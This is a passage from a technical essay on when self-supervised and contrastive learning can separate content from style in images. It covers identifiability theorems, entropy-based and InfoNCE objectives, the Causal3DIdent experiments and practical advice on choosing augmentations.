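The density must also be smooth, with $p_z(z) > 0$ almost everywhere on a region without gaps or holes. To see why, let hue run from −2 (red) to 2 (green), and suppose that the dataset has no digits with hues between −1 and 1. Recolouring shifts the hue by at most 0.1. Now take an encoder whose content output is

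$$\hat c = c + k(s),$$

where $k$ is 0 for $s \le -0.5$, 1 for $s \ge 0.5$, and rises smoothly in between. No pair ever crosses the gap, so $\hat c$ agrees within every pair, but it differs between red and green digits of the same shape. The encoder can even be invertible, by returning $s$ as its other output. If the dataset had included intermediate hues, some pairs would have fallen where $k$ rises and exposed the dependence. Recolouring that jumped from red to green would also have exposed it.

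The remaining assumption is that every style variable sometimes changes, and can move freely to nearby values when it does. In symbols, for each style variable $l$ there must be a subset $A$ that contains $l$, with $p_A(A) > 0$, such that $p(\tilde s_A \mid s_A)$ is smooth and positive on some open set around $s_A$. A variable that never changes counts as content by definition. A subtler failure occurs when two style variables change only in lockstep. If every augmentation raises hue and brightness by the same amount, their difference is the same in both views:

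$$\tilde s_1 - \tilde s_2 = s_1 - s_2.$$

The encoder can then return $c + s_1 - s_2$ as content, and its outputs for the two views will still agree, even though both style variables change in every pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that edits to pixels tend to change several hidden variables in a correlated way, so this could easily happen in practice. It also matters that style can change to nearby values. If recolouring always replaced $s$ with $-s$, the strength of the colour, $s^2$, would never change, and the encoder could include it in the content.

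The theorems also take the number of content variables as known.

### A generative model of pairs

Suppose a learner fits a complete model of how pairs arise, with its own density $\hat p_z$, its own rule for changing style and its own mixing function $\hat f$. The model meets the assumptions above, has the right numbers of content and style variables, and matches the distribution of pairs exactly:

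$$\hat p(x, \tilde x) = p(x, \tilde x) \quad \text{for all } x, \tilde x.$$

By the theorem, inverting the model then gives an encoder, $g = \hat f^{-1}$, whose first $n_c$ outputs block-identify the content. The negative results of the previous section concerned models that only had to match the distribution of single images, $p(x)$. Here the model has to match the joint distribution of two images, which the rotated model can't do while keeping its own content fixed.

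With unlimited data, maximum likelihood would find such a model. But the model must generate whole images to recover a few hidden variables, and von Kügelgen and colleagues note that generative modelling tends not to scale well to complex, high-dimensional observations.

### An invertible encoder

The alternative is to train the encoder directly. Let $g$ be a smooth, invertible function from images to $n$ numbers, where $n = n_c + n_s$, and minimise the average disagreement between the two views in the first $n_c$ outputs:

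$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Align}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| g(x)_{1:n_c} - g(\tilde x)_{1:n_c} \big\|^2.$$

Any minimizer $g$ block-identifies the content. The other $n_s$ outputs can differ between the views and hold whatever else is needed to reconstruct the image.

Invertibility is essential here because an unrestricted encoder could return zero for every image, which gives perfect agreement but no information. An invertible encoder must keep all the information in its outputs, and it can't put style in the first $n_c$ of them without causing disagreement. Some networks are invertible by construction, but this requirement severely limits their architecture, and popular methods for training on augmented images don't use them.

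### Why style cannot enter the aligned outputs

All three theorems share the core of their proof. Write the first $n_c$ outputs as a function of the true hidden variables, $\hat c = h_c(c, s)$. The first step shows that these outputs are equal across views with probability one:

$$h_c(c, s) = h_c(c, \tilde s).$$

For the invertible encoder, this holds because the true inverse $f^{-1}$ has zero loss, so every minimiser does too. For the generative model, it holds because the model copies its own content exactly and its pairs have the same distribution as the real ones.

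The second step shows by contradiction that $h_c$ does not depend on any style variable. If it did, the derivative of some output with respect to some style variable $s_l$ would be nonzero at some point $(c^*, s^*)$. Derivatives of smooth functions are continuous, so this output would strictly increase or strictly decrease in $s_l$ throughout a small interval around $s_l^*$. If $s_l$ were in the upper half of this interval, $\tilde s_l$ were in the lower half, and everything else were the same, the two views would get different outputs.

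A single such pair would not matter, since an event of probability zero can't affect the average loss. But the difference

$$\psi(c, s, \tilde s) = |h_c(c, s) - h_c(c, \tilde s)|$$

is a continuous function, so if it is positive for one pair, it is also positive for all sufficiently similar pairs. The assumptions guarantee that pairs like these really occur. The density $p_z$ is positive almost everywhere, some subset $A$ containing $l$ has positive probability, and the new style can take any value near the old one. The views therefore disagree with positive probability, which contradicts the first step. So $h_c$ depends on $c$ alone.

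For the generative model and the invertible encoder, no content is lost because the whole map $h = g \circ f$ is invertible. Suppose that two contents $c_1$ and $c_2$ gave the same output $\hat c$. As style varied, each content would fill an open region of the space of remaining outputs available at $\hat c$. These regions could not overlap, and together with the regions of any other contents that gave $\hat c$, they would have to cover the space. A connected space can't be split into non-overlapping open regions, so only one content can give each output.

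### Maximum entropy for ordinary encoders

Without an invertible architecture, something else has to prevent collapse. The third theorem uses entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. Let $g$ be any smooth function from images to the open unit cube $(0,1)^{n_c}$, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AlignMaxEnt}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| g(x) - g(\tilde x) \big\|^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the differential entropy, $-\int q \log q$ for an output with density $q$. The encoder now has only $n_c$ outputs.

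Confining the outputs to the unit cube bounds the entropy term. Without this limit, the encoder could raise the entropy indefinitely by scaling up its outputs. As the survey *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains, the entropy of a vector confined to a set is at most the logarithm of the set's volume, and only the uniform distribution reaches this maximum. The unit cube has volume 1, so the entropy is at most 0. Neither term of the objective can therefore be negative, and their total is zero only if the outputs are perfectly aligned and uniformly distributed.

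To show that zero is achievable, the proof uses the Darmois construction, which in the previous section produced a false hidden source from the brightness of a pixel. Here it acts on the true content:

$$d_i(c) = P(C_i \le c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n_c.$$

Each $d_i$ is a conditional distribution function evaluated at the content's value, so the vector $d(c)$ is uniform on the cube. For example, if the content is a single standard normal variable, then $d(c) = \Phi(c)$. An encoder that extracts the content and then applies $d$ gives the same output for both views, and the output is uniform, so its loss is zero. Every other minimiser must also have zero loss, so by the argument in the previous subsection, its outputs do not depend on style.

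Maximising entropy also penalises the loss of content. If there are two content variables and both outputs depend only on the first, the outputs lie on a curve, which has no area, so their entropy is minus infinity. The entropy is also minus infinity if the encoder returns a constant. Including style could add variety, but it would break the alignment, and it isn't needed because the content can already fill the cube.

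### What the entropy argument misses

Von Kügelgen and colleagues concluded that the map from content to output must be invertible, which would complete the proof. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to this conclusion with two content variables.

The idea is easiest to see with one variable. If $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then so is the fractional part of $2u$, but this map sends 0.2 and 0.7 to the same value. It jumps at $u = 0.5$, so the requirement of smoothness excludes it. With two variables the jump can disappear. Choose a whole number $k$, and send each pair $(u_1, u_2)$ to the point of a disc with radius $r$ and angle $\theta$, where

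$$r = \sqrt{u_1}, \qquad \theta = 2\pi k u_2.$$

For $k = 1$ this map wraps the square once around a disc, and for $k = 2$ twice. In both cases the result is uniform on the disc. A second smooth map turns the disc back into a square and keeps the distribution uniform. An encoder that extracts the two content variables and applies both maps ignores style, gives uniform outputs and achieves a loss of exactly zero. But with $k = 2$, it always gives the contents $(u_1, u_2)$ and $(u_1, u_2 + \tfrac12)$ the same representation.

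The encoder can lose all the information needed for classification. Suppose that the label is 1 when $u_2 > \tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. Each representation is then equally likely to come from either class, so the best possible classifier is right half the time, even though the encoder minimises the objective exactly. The entropy is unchanged because it measures spread rather than information. The map doubles every small area, which adds $\log 2$ to the entropy, but it also lays two sheets on top of each other, which subtracts $\log 2$.

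The original proof has a gap because it relies on a false proposition from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). According to that proposition, a differentiable map between two suitable spaces must be one-to-one if it carries one positive, finite density to another. The wrapped square satisfies these conditions but is two-to-one.

Cai and colleagues had relied on the same reasoning for pairs of images and captions, and they revised their theorem. The corrected version guarantees that the representation depends only on content and is locally invertible around almost every value of the content. Two similar shapes then get different representations, but two very different shapes might get the same one. The October 2026 survey still presents the map as invertible.

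The full result holds again if the map from content to output is proper and its Jacobian determinant is never zero. Roughly, a proper map sends content near the edge of its range to outputs near the edge of the cube. The wrapped square violates this because contents with $u_1$ close to 0 produce outputs near the centre. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves a block result for several modalities. It includes properness in its assumptions about the mixing functions and presents this as milder than requiring diffeomorphisms. The alignment and entropy objective does not enforce properness.

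For a robust classifier, this error is less serious than a leak of style would be. The part of the theorem that excludes style still holds, so changes of ink still can't alter the output. Accuracy may suffer, but testing on ordinary labelled images will show whether the encoder has merged contents with different labels.

### The link to InfoNCE and Barlow Twins

Engineers don't usually compute the entropy of a representation. Many use contrastive learning, which pulls the two views of an image together and pushes different images apart. Its most common objective is InfoNCE. With representations scaled to length 1 and $M$ other images $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$, called negatives, it is

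$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\log \frac{e^{g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{g(x)^\top g(x_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

The inner product $g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)$ is 1 when the views have identical representations, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes nearby representations from distant ones. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 100 negatives, a collapsed encoder, which gives every image the same representation, has a loss of $\log 101 \approx 4.6$. The loss is about 2.7 for an encoder that aligns the views and places all the negatives at right angles to them.

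Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out the limit of many negatives. After subtracting $\log M$, the loss approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{g(x)^\top g(x^-)/\tau}.$$

The first term measures alignment. For vectors of length 1, $\|a - b\|^2 = 2 - 2a^\top b$, so raising the inner product is the same as lowering the squared distance. The inner average in the second term is large when many other images have representations close to that of $x$, so it acts as an estimate of the density around $g(x)$. The average logarithm of a density is minus the entropy, so minimising the sum roughly means minimising disagreement and maximising entropy, as in the theorem. The gap between the loss and its limit shrinks at least as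 fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$ as the number of negatives $M$ grows.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues take this as a theoretical justification for InfoNCE, and an encoder trained with it recovered the content in their simulations. The justification is inexact, however, because InfoNCE places its outputs on a sphere instead of a cube, and its density estimate blurs details smaller than a scale set by the temperature. Cai and colleagues point out that InfoNCE and the objective with exact entropy may have different minimisers, and they restrict their formal guarantee to the exact-entropy objective.

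Barlow Twins, another popular method, uses no negatives. It computes the correlation between each output for one view and each output for the other, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. Ones on the diagonal mean the views agree, and zeros elsewhere mean different outputs are uncorrelated. The ideal encoder from the entropy theorem satisfies both conditions, because the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a cube are independent.

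But the reverse need not hold, as von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, given two independent standard normal content variables, $c_1$ and $c_2$, an encoder could return $(c_1, c_1^2)$. The two outputs are uncorrelated, since $\mathbb{E}[c_1^3] = 0$, and both agree across views, so the encoder achieves the ideal correlation matrix even though it discards $c_2$. When von Kügelgen and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether methods that avoid collapse by other means, such as BYOL and SimSiam, also maximise entropy.

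### Coordinates within the content

The theorems recover content as a block, but not the individual variables within it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen used a swirl to show that independence alone does not identify sources. The same swirl applies in the uniform cube, where it can mix two content variables without changing alignment or uniformity.

Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, proposes a way to separate the individual variables by giving up exact copying. Each image $i$ gets a recorded augmentation strength $t_i$, and its content variables fluctuate between views around stable means. The variance of content variable $j$ depends on the strength through

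$$\log \operatorname{Var}(c_j \mid i) = b_{0j} + b_j^\top t_i.$$

The vector $b_j$ distinguishes the variable from the others. Suppose that the variances of horizontal and vertical position are $e^{t}$ and $e^{2t}$. If an encoder returns the sum and difference of the two positions, each divided by $\sqrt2$, instead of the positions themselves, the covariance of its outputs is $(e^{t} - e^{2t})/2$. This is zero at $t = 0$ but about −2.3 at $t = 1$, so the mixing can be detected once the strength varies between images. If the two variances were equal at every strength, the covariance would always be zero and nothing would distinguish the two encoders.

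Smith proves that distinct fingerprints identify every content variable, up to order, scale and shift, if the fluctuations are Gaussian and independent and the means and strengths vary enough between images. The method recovered the variables almost perfectly in synthetic tests. The image experiments used augmentations aimed at factors the experimenter already knew, so the approach requires a fairly good idea of the content in advance.

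### Distances within the content

A classifier that uses the whole block doesn't need separate coordinates, but it can depend on distances. The entropy objective spreads out common content values and compresses rare ones. With one standard normal content variable, the ideal encoder returns $\Phi(c)$ or $1 - \Phi(c)$. Moving $c$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by about 0.04, but moving it from 3 to 3.1 changes the output by only about 0.0004. So among unusual digits, a tiny shift in the representation can correspond to a substantial change of shape. With several content variables, the objective doesn't even determine the distances, because the swirl changes them without making the objective worse.

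Zimmermann and colleagues do recover distances in the space of hidden variables, up to a constant scale. They assume that the hidden variables are uniform on a sphere and that the second view's variables follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution (a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere) centred on the first view's. If the temperature suits this distribution, minimising InfoNCE with unlimited negatives recovers all the hidden variables up to that scale and a rotation or reflection. But every hidden variable must be able to change between views, while von Kügelgen and colleagues need pairs in which the content never changes.

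Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, examined what happens to the distance result when some variables stay fixed. Let $u$ be the fixed part and $v$ the part that changes. They prove that the map

$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\|(u, \lambda v)\|},$$

with $\lambda$ slightly below 1, has a lower loss than any map that preserves distances. They regard this as a failure, because the objective rewards a distorted geometry. For separating content from style it is partly good news, since the distortion shrinks the style. But the scaling to length 1 also shifts the content outputs by an amount that depends on $u$, so distances between contents change too.

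Their synthetic experiments suggest that the distortion can be severe. The hidden variables were the three coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the experiments tested whether a general-purpose network could recover them from five kinds of observation. When all three coordinates could change between views, a linear readout explained at least 99% of their variance in every case. With one coordinate fixed, this fell to between 5% and 13% for three kinds of observation, and to 25% and 72% for the other two. Some drop is desirable, because an ideal content encoder discards the two coordinates that change. But an encoder that kept the fixed coordinate in linearly readable form would still score about 33%. The lowest scores suggest that the networks also distorted or lost the content.

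Encoders designed to mirror the inverse of the generating process scored at least 88% in the four cases where such an inverse was available, but designing them requires knowing the process. *SplitJEPA* (2026) instead assumes a specific predictive model of how the hidden variables behave along a trajectory. Under that model, it recovers the unchanging block and the changing block separately, each up to an orthogonal transformation, which preserves distances.

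### Finite data and imperfect training

The theorems describe encoders that exactly minimise the objective over the full distribution of pairs. A very small loss is weaker evidence than it seems. Take the rotated encoder, which returns $(c + s)/\sqrt2$. If recolouring adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the hue, the average squared disagreement is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(s - \tilde s)^2}{2} = \frac{0.01}{2} = 0.005,$$

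which an engineer could easily take for imperfect optimisation. If recolouring draws a completely new hue each time, the disagreement rises to 1. Small changes of style are enough for the theorems, but large ones make a leak of style about 200 times as costly here and therefore much easier to detect.

Wang and Isola note that no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform if all views come from a finite collection of images. Perfect alignment gives all the augmented copies of one image the same representation, so 60,000 images produce at most 60,000 points, which can't fill a continuous sphere. In practice, training may also stop far from the global minimum.

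### Images that the mixing function cannot produce

The theorems constrain the encoder only on the data manifold. Suppose we take an invertible encoder that block-identifies the content and add to its first output a million times the squared distance between the image and the manifold. The added term is zero on the manifold, so the two encoders agree on every training pair and have the same loss, and the theorem applies to both. An attacker who moves an image slightly off the manifold would barely change the original encoder's output, but could change the modified encoder's first output by a large amount.

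## Choosing the augmentations and the size of the representation

Before training on paired views, an engineer has to choose the augmentations and the number of encoder outputs. The augmentations matter more because they determine what counts as content. Content is whatever the two views always share, so any property that no augmentation changes is content, even if it has nothing to do with the label.

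Suppose two clerks scan the handwritten digits, and one clerk's scanner leaves a faint grain in the image. If this clerk scanned most of the low digits, the grain predicts the label. An engineer who only recolours the digits never changes the grain, so the content is the pair (shape, grain), and an encoder that block-identifies the content must keep both. A classifier trained on the encoder's outputs may rely on the grain, and an attacker could change its prediction by altering each pixel by one or two levels out of 255. The grain is a brittle feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. Even a perfect separation of content from style does not remove it, so the engineer would need an augmentation that varies the grain, such as random noise, blurring or adversarial examples.

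The opposite mistake is to choose augmentations that discard information about the label. If the engineer rotates the digits by arbitrary angles, orientation becomes style, and a 6 has the same content as a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the images. A classifier that uses only the content can't distinguish them better than chance, so its accuracy can't exceed 90%. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging, where the brightness of a patch of tissue, for example, might be the symptom.

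### An experiment with known hidden variables

In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images, to find out what common augmentations keep and discard. Each image shows one of seven objects (a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head) above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. The object's class and ten numbers determine the image: three each for the object's position and rotation, one each for the hues of the object, the ground and the spotlight, and one for the spotlight's position. The class, the ground and the lighting vary independently, but the object's position, rotation and hue depend on its class and sometimes on its surroundings. Hares, for instance, tend to match the colours around them.

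The team trained ResNet-18 encoders, which are fairly small convolutional networks, with InfoNCE and eight outputs, then fitted simple models to predict each hidden variable from those outputs. Some encoders learned from ordinary edits to the pixels, such as large crops, which kept at least 80% of the image's area, or small crops, which could keep as little as 8%. Others learned from pairs made by changing the hidden variables directly and finding the closest rendered image, which is impossible with real photographs.

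The table gives the accuracy for the class and the share of variance explained for the other variables.

| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Ground hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation of the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
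| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Hidden hues changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Hidden positions changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Hidden positions and hues changed | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, class accuracy was 0.14, no better than guessing among seven objects. The encoder had learned the hue of the ground and almost nothing else. This hue survives most crops and differs between images, so it largely identifies which views come from the same image, and InfoNCE trains the encoder only to match such views. Colour distortion removes this shortcut, but on its own it leaves others, such as the position of the object. Together, crops and colour distortion disrupted enough shortcuts that the encoder had to learn the class.

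Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that combining small crops with colour distortion isolates the class as the only content, but their results don't quite support this. With that combination, the outputs still explained 93% of the variance in the spotlight's position, which is independent of the class in this dataset. If the two were correlated in another dataset, a classifier trained on this representation could use the spotlight's position to predict the class. Directly changing the hidden positions and hues reduced the explained variance to 7%.

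When the team repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins, the result also depended on the weight on decorrelation, which has no role in the definition of content. With small crops and colour distortion, the default weight gave a class accuracy of 0.81, and the outputs explained 85% of the variance in the ground's hue. At ten times that weight, the accuracy rose to 0.99 and the explained variance in the ground's hue fell to 16%.

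The combination did worse on real images, a set of more than a million photographs of objects that a robotic arm moves. The encoder recovered no more than 3% of the variation in the object's shape with any of the augmentations, alone or together. The low resolution probably explains much of this failure, because the photographs measured only 64 by 64 pixels and even a network trained with the true shapes reached just 25% on the unedited images.

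### Why edits to pixels break the assumptions

Neither kind of edit was meant to change the class, so by the theorem the class should have been recoverable in every row of the table. It was recoverable in the rows with edits to the hidden variables, but edits to pixels violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways.

Augmentations can take an image off the data manifold. Causal3DIdent represents each hue with a single number, but colour distortion produces combinations of brightness, saturation and hue that the renderer cannot produce. The edited images therefore have extra hidden variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that if the two views share any of these variables, the encoder may store them as content in place of the class.

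Pixel edits can also cause the lockstep changes described in the previous section. For example, turning the whole image by 90 degrees rotates the object and moves it to a different place in the scene. Crops can change the content itself. A crop that covers 8% of the image may miss the object, in which case the two views no longer share a class.

Finally, the theorem assumes continuous hidden variables and an exact minimum of the loss. Real training compares each image with a limited number of others, and an encoder can often tell these apart without storing everything that the two views share. For example, when only the hidden hues changed, all three coordinates of the object's position were content, but the final outputs explained only 15% of the variance in one of them. The layer before the outputs explained 88%.

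Engineers commonly discard the final layers after training and use the output of an earlier layer, which works better for other tasks. This is risky for a classifier that should ignore style, because the theorem covers only the final outputs. With small crops and colour distortion, the final outputs explained 2% of the variance in the ground's hue, while the earlier layer explained 58%.

### How many outputs the encoder needs

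The theorems assume that the number of content variables is known, but it rarely is. In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with fewer than five outputs learned a mixture of the content variables and lost the remaining content information. With more than five, the extra outputs encoded style.

An encoder can have too many outputs even when it has exactly as many as there are content variables. When the content variables were correlated with one another, three outputs were enough to capture nearly all of the content. An encoder with five outputs then had more than it needed, and its outputs explained 37% of the variance in style, compared with about 6% when the variables were independent.

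An encoder with more outputs than there are content variables tends to encode style, because doing so raises the entropy. Suppose there are five content variables and six outputs. An encoder that ignores style confines its outputs to a five-dimensional surface inside the six-dimensional cube, so its entropy is minus infinity. Encoding a little style worsens alignment somewhat but makes the entropy finite. With the exact entropy objective, the encoder will therefore always use some style, however heavily the engineer weights alignment.

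InfoNCE is more forgiving, because its estimate of entropy blurs fine detail. Take the version from the simulations, which measures similarity by minus the squared distance and has a temperature of 1, and put a weight $\lambda$ on the alignment term. Now add a spare output $as$, where $s$ is a style variable independent of all the other outputs and $a$ is a small scale factor. With many negatives, the loss changes by approximately

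$$a^2\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}(s - \tilde s)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s - s^-)^2\Big),$$

where $\tilde s$ is the style of the other view and $s^-$ is the style of a different image. Storing style lowers the loss only if

$$\lambda < \frac{\mathbb{E}(s - s^-)^2}{\mathbb{E}(s - \tilde s)^2}.$$

As $a$ grows, the harm rises in proportion to $a^2$ while the benefit rises more slowly, so if a small amount of style doesn't help more than it harms, a large amount won't either.

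The threshold depends on how strongly the augmentations change the style. If hue has variance 1 and recolouring adds noise with standard deviation 0.1, the ratio is about 200, and an encoder trained with the usual $\lambda = 1$ will store the hue. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the ratio falls to 3. For a content variable, the denominator is zero, so storing it always improves the objective.

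Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) report a result consistent with this in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*. They trained encoders on images of simple coloured shapes with weak, medium and strong augmentations. At the standard weight on alignment, the score for predicting style from the representation was 0.75 with weak augmentations and 0.38 with strong ones. When they raised the weight until the two views of each image had nearly identical representations, the score fell to between 0.04 and 0.08 at all three strengths. The score for content was 1.0 throughout. An engineer who doesn't know the number of content variables can therefore choose too many outputs rather than too few and raise the weight on alignment.

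### Diversity in the sampling

Strong augmentations help to expose style, but some theorists want pairs to vary even more. Zaliaduonis and colleagues define a diversity condition that a learner needs in order to recover all the hidden variables with their distances intact. Let $P_Z$ be the distribution of the hidden variables and $P_{\tilde Z \mid z}$ the distribution of the second view's variables when those of the first are $z$. The condition is that, for almost every $z$ and every region $A$,

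$$P_{\tilde Z \mid z}(A) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P_Z(A) = 0.$$

Starting from almost any image, the second view must be able to fall in every region where images occur. Augmentations that preserve content violate this condition by design, because the second view always has the same content as the first.

The previous section described an experiment with three hidden variables, one of which stayed fixed. In a further experiment, with ten variables, fixing one reduced the variance that a linear readout could explain from at least 97% to about 2%. With nine fixed, the readout explained between 30% and 43%. An encoder that kept exactly the fixed variables, in a linearly readable form, would have scored about 10% with one fixed and 90% with nine, so these networks too seem to have distorted or lost much of the content.

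Zaliaduonis and colleagues propose a corrected version of InfoNCE that draws its negatives from images with the same content as the original, which in practice would be further augmented copies of it. They prove that encoders that preserve distances minimise this loss, though others may too. In the experiments with three hidden variables, the correction raised the linear readout to 60–65% for four of the five kinds of observation. On the fifth, it gave 62%, compared with an average of 72% for standard InfoNCE, whose results varied widely between runs.

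For someone who wants content without style, this correction goes in the wrong direction. It compares only images that share their content, so an encoder gains nothing by telling different contents apart. Let $u$ be the single fixed variable and $v$ the two that change, with $(u, v)$ on the unit sphere, and consider the encoder

$$h(u, v) = (|u|, v).$$

For two images with the same $u$, the inner product of the outputs is $u^2 + v^\top \tilde v$, the same as for the true variables. This encoder therefore minimises the corrected loss, although it keeps all of the style and discards the sign of the content. If the label were the sign of $u$, a classifier using this encoder's output could do no better than chance. A linear readout would recover both changing variables and nothing of the fixed one, for a score of 67%. The measured scores are close to this, which suggests that the trained networks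 learned a similar encoding.

The same team also trained encoders on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three architectures of similar size. The full set of augmentations gave the highest accuracy for every architecture. Leaving out crops widened the gap between the convolutional network and a plain network with no built-in structure for images. These results are consistent with those on Causal3DIdent, where combining augmentations was also important, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much style the encoders kept.

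### Recording how strong each augmentation was

Smith's method for separating the individual content variables depends on recorded augmentation strengths that differ between images. A constant strength isn't enough.

Suppose that the content is the horizontal position $p_1$ and vertical position $p_2$ of a shape, and that the augmentation jitters both. If the jitter has variance 1 horizontally and 4 vertically in every image, an encoder can halve the vertical position before mixing:

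$$\hat c_1 = \frac{p_1 + p_2/2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat c_2 = \frac{p_1 - p_2/2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Across the views of one image, the covariance of these outputs is $(1 - 4/4)/2 = 0$. With Gaussian jitter, they are as independent as the true positions, so the data contain no evidence against them. The same construction works whenever the ratio of the two variances is the same in every image.

The trick fails for the variances $e^t$ and $e^{2t}$ from the previous section, because their ratio changes with the strength $t$. To keep the mixed outputs uncorrelated, the encoder would have to multiply the vertical position by 1 when $t = 0$ and by about 0.61 when $t = 1$. It can't do this, because the same encoder processes both images. One recorded strength can separate any number of variables this way if the logarithms of their variances change with it at different rates. Variables whose log-variances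 change at the same rate stay mixed with one another.

Smith tested the method on dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, with augmentations that moved the shape horizontally or vertically or changed its size. Each of the 20,000 images had eight views, and the strengths of the augmentations were fixed for each image. The learner was given the strengths but had to infer which augmentation affected which output. When every image had the same strengths, the average correlation between each true variable and its matching output was 0.84. When the strengths varied moderately between images, the correlation rose to 0.93, and the learner matched augmentations to outputs correctly in all five runs. The representation as a whole predicted the variables about equally well in both cases, so the variation mainly changed how the encoder arranged the information.

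With the largest variation in strength, the correlation fell to 0.58 and the encoder lost much of the information about position and size. This setting also made the average squared jitter about 7.4 times as large, so the experiment can't show whether the variation or the larger jitter caused these losses. In a test on rendered scenes, Smith assigned two outputs to each of the object, floor and wall hues. The pairs matched their hues better than chance in all six runs, but the match was far from perfect.

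A classifier needs only the block of content, so separate coordinates are mainly useful for letting an engineer later delete one, such as the scanner's grain. Isolating the grain requires an augmentation that targets it, and an engineer who has that augmentation could simply use it to turn the grain into style. Separate coordinates are therefore more useful when it isn't yet clear which properties the label depends on.

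### Keeping style in separate spaces

Eastwood and colleagues deal with the same uncertainty by keeping the style and storing it separately from the content. They write that "one task's style may be another's content". For example, colour is a distraction in recognising a car but helps to identify a flower.

Their method divides the representation into one space for content and one for each type of augmentation. With recolouring and rotation, there are three kinds of pairs. When the two views differ in both colour settings and angle, their representations must match in the content space. When the views differ only in angle, their representations must match in the colour space, and when they differ only in colour settings, in the rotation space.

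Alignment alone would let the colour space encode content as well as colour, since its pairs share both. The objective prevents this by maximising the joint entropy of all the spaces. A second copy of the content adds nothing to the joint entropy, so the entropy is higher when the colour space uses its capacity for colour instead. A separate entropy term for the content space ensures that the content isn't spread over the other spaces.

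The method's theorem states that the content is block-identified and each style variable is recovered up to an invertible function. It requires the content and all the style variables to be independent of one another after augmentation. If low digits are mostly green and recolouring only shifts the hue a little, colour still depends on shape, and the theorem doesn't apply. Replacing the colour with a completely random one would satisfy the condition. Eastwood and colleagues concede that partial changes to a style that depends on content are arguably the most realistic case. Their proof also relies on the false proposition that left a gap in the original entropy theorem, using it to show that the content map is invertible and that the style spaces contain no content.

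They tried the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with one style space for crops and flips and another for changes of colour and blur. The method improved average performance on 13 other tasks, such as recognising textures and locating birds, when measured at the final outputs. Training this way from scratch gave the largest improvement but reduced accuracy on ImageNet itself. At the earlier layer that engineers normally use, fine-tuning an existing model with the method helped only marginally, and training from scratch made performance worse. This layer still outperformed the final outputs by about 20 percentage points.

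Separate spaces make sense when one encoder has to serve several tasks, or when the engineer doesn't yet know the label. If the label is known and the classifier must withstand changes of style, it should use only the content space, because it could learn to depend on the style spaces if it had access to them. Training the style spaces then has no obvious benefit.

### A procedure for a given label

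1. List the properties that determine the label, and those that an attacker or a new setting might change. Include faint properties such as grain, compression and blur, because the encoder may keep anything that the augmentations leave alone.
2. Find an edit for each property that should count as style. Draw the strength of each edit independently, make the changes large, and include intermediate values. For photographs of objects, combining crops with colour distortion is a sensible start.
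3. Look at a sample of the augmented pairs and ask whether both views clearly deserve the same label. Weaken any edit that fails, for example by limiting rotations of digits to small angles or by setting a larger minimum size for crops.
4. Choose more outputs than the content is likely to need. Raise the weight on alignment until two views of one image differ far less than two different images do, but stop if accuracy on the label starts to fall.
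5. Train the classifier on the final outputs of the encoder. If only an earlier layer gives acceptable accuracy, treat it as a representation that may contain style.
6. Try to predict known style properties, such as the background colour or the scanner, from the layer that the classifier uses. If this works for a property that is independent of the content, strengthen the edit that varies it and train again.

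## Using domains, modalities or auxiliary variables when pairs are missing

Paired views require an edit for every property that should count as style, and sometimes no such edit exists. Suppose that nobody can imitate the grain of the second clerk's scanner, and that no digit ever passed through both scanners. The archive may still record who scanned each image, or contain a typed description or a date. Each of these records can stand in for pairs, but only under further assumptions, some of which are much easier to believe than others. (Grouped photographs of one object, which come up later, are closer to ordinary pairs.)

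### Matching content across domains

Images from one source form a domain. In the usual model, content has the same distribution in all $N$ domains, while the distribution of style differs:

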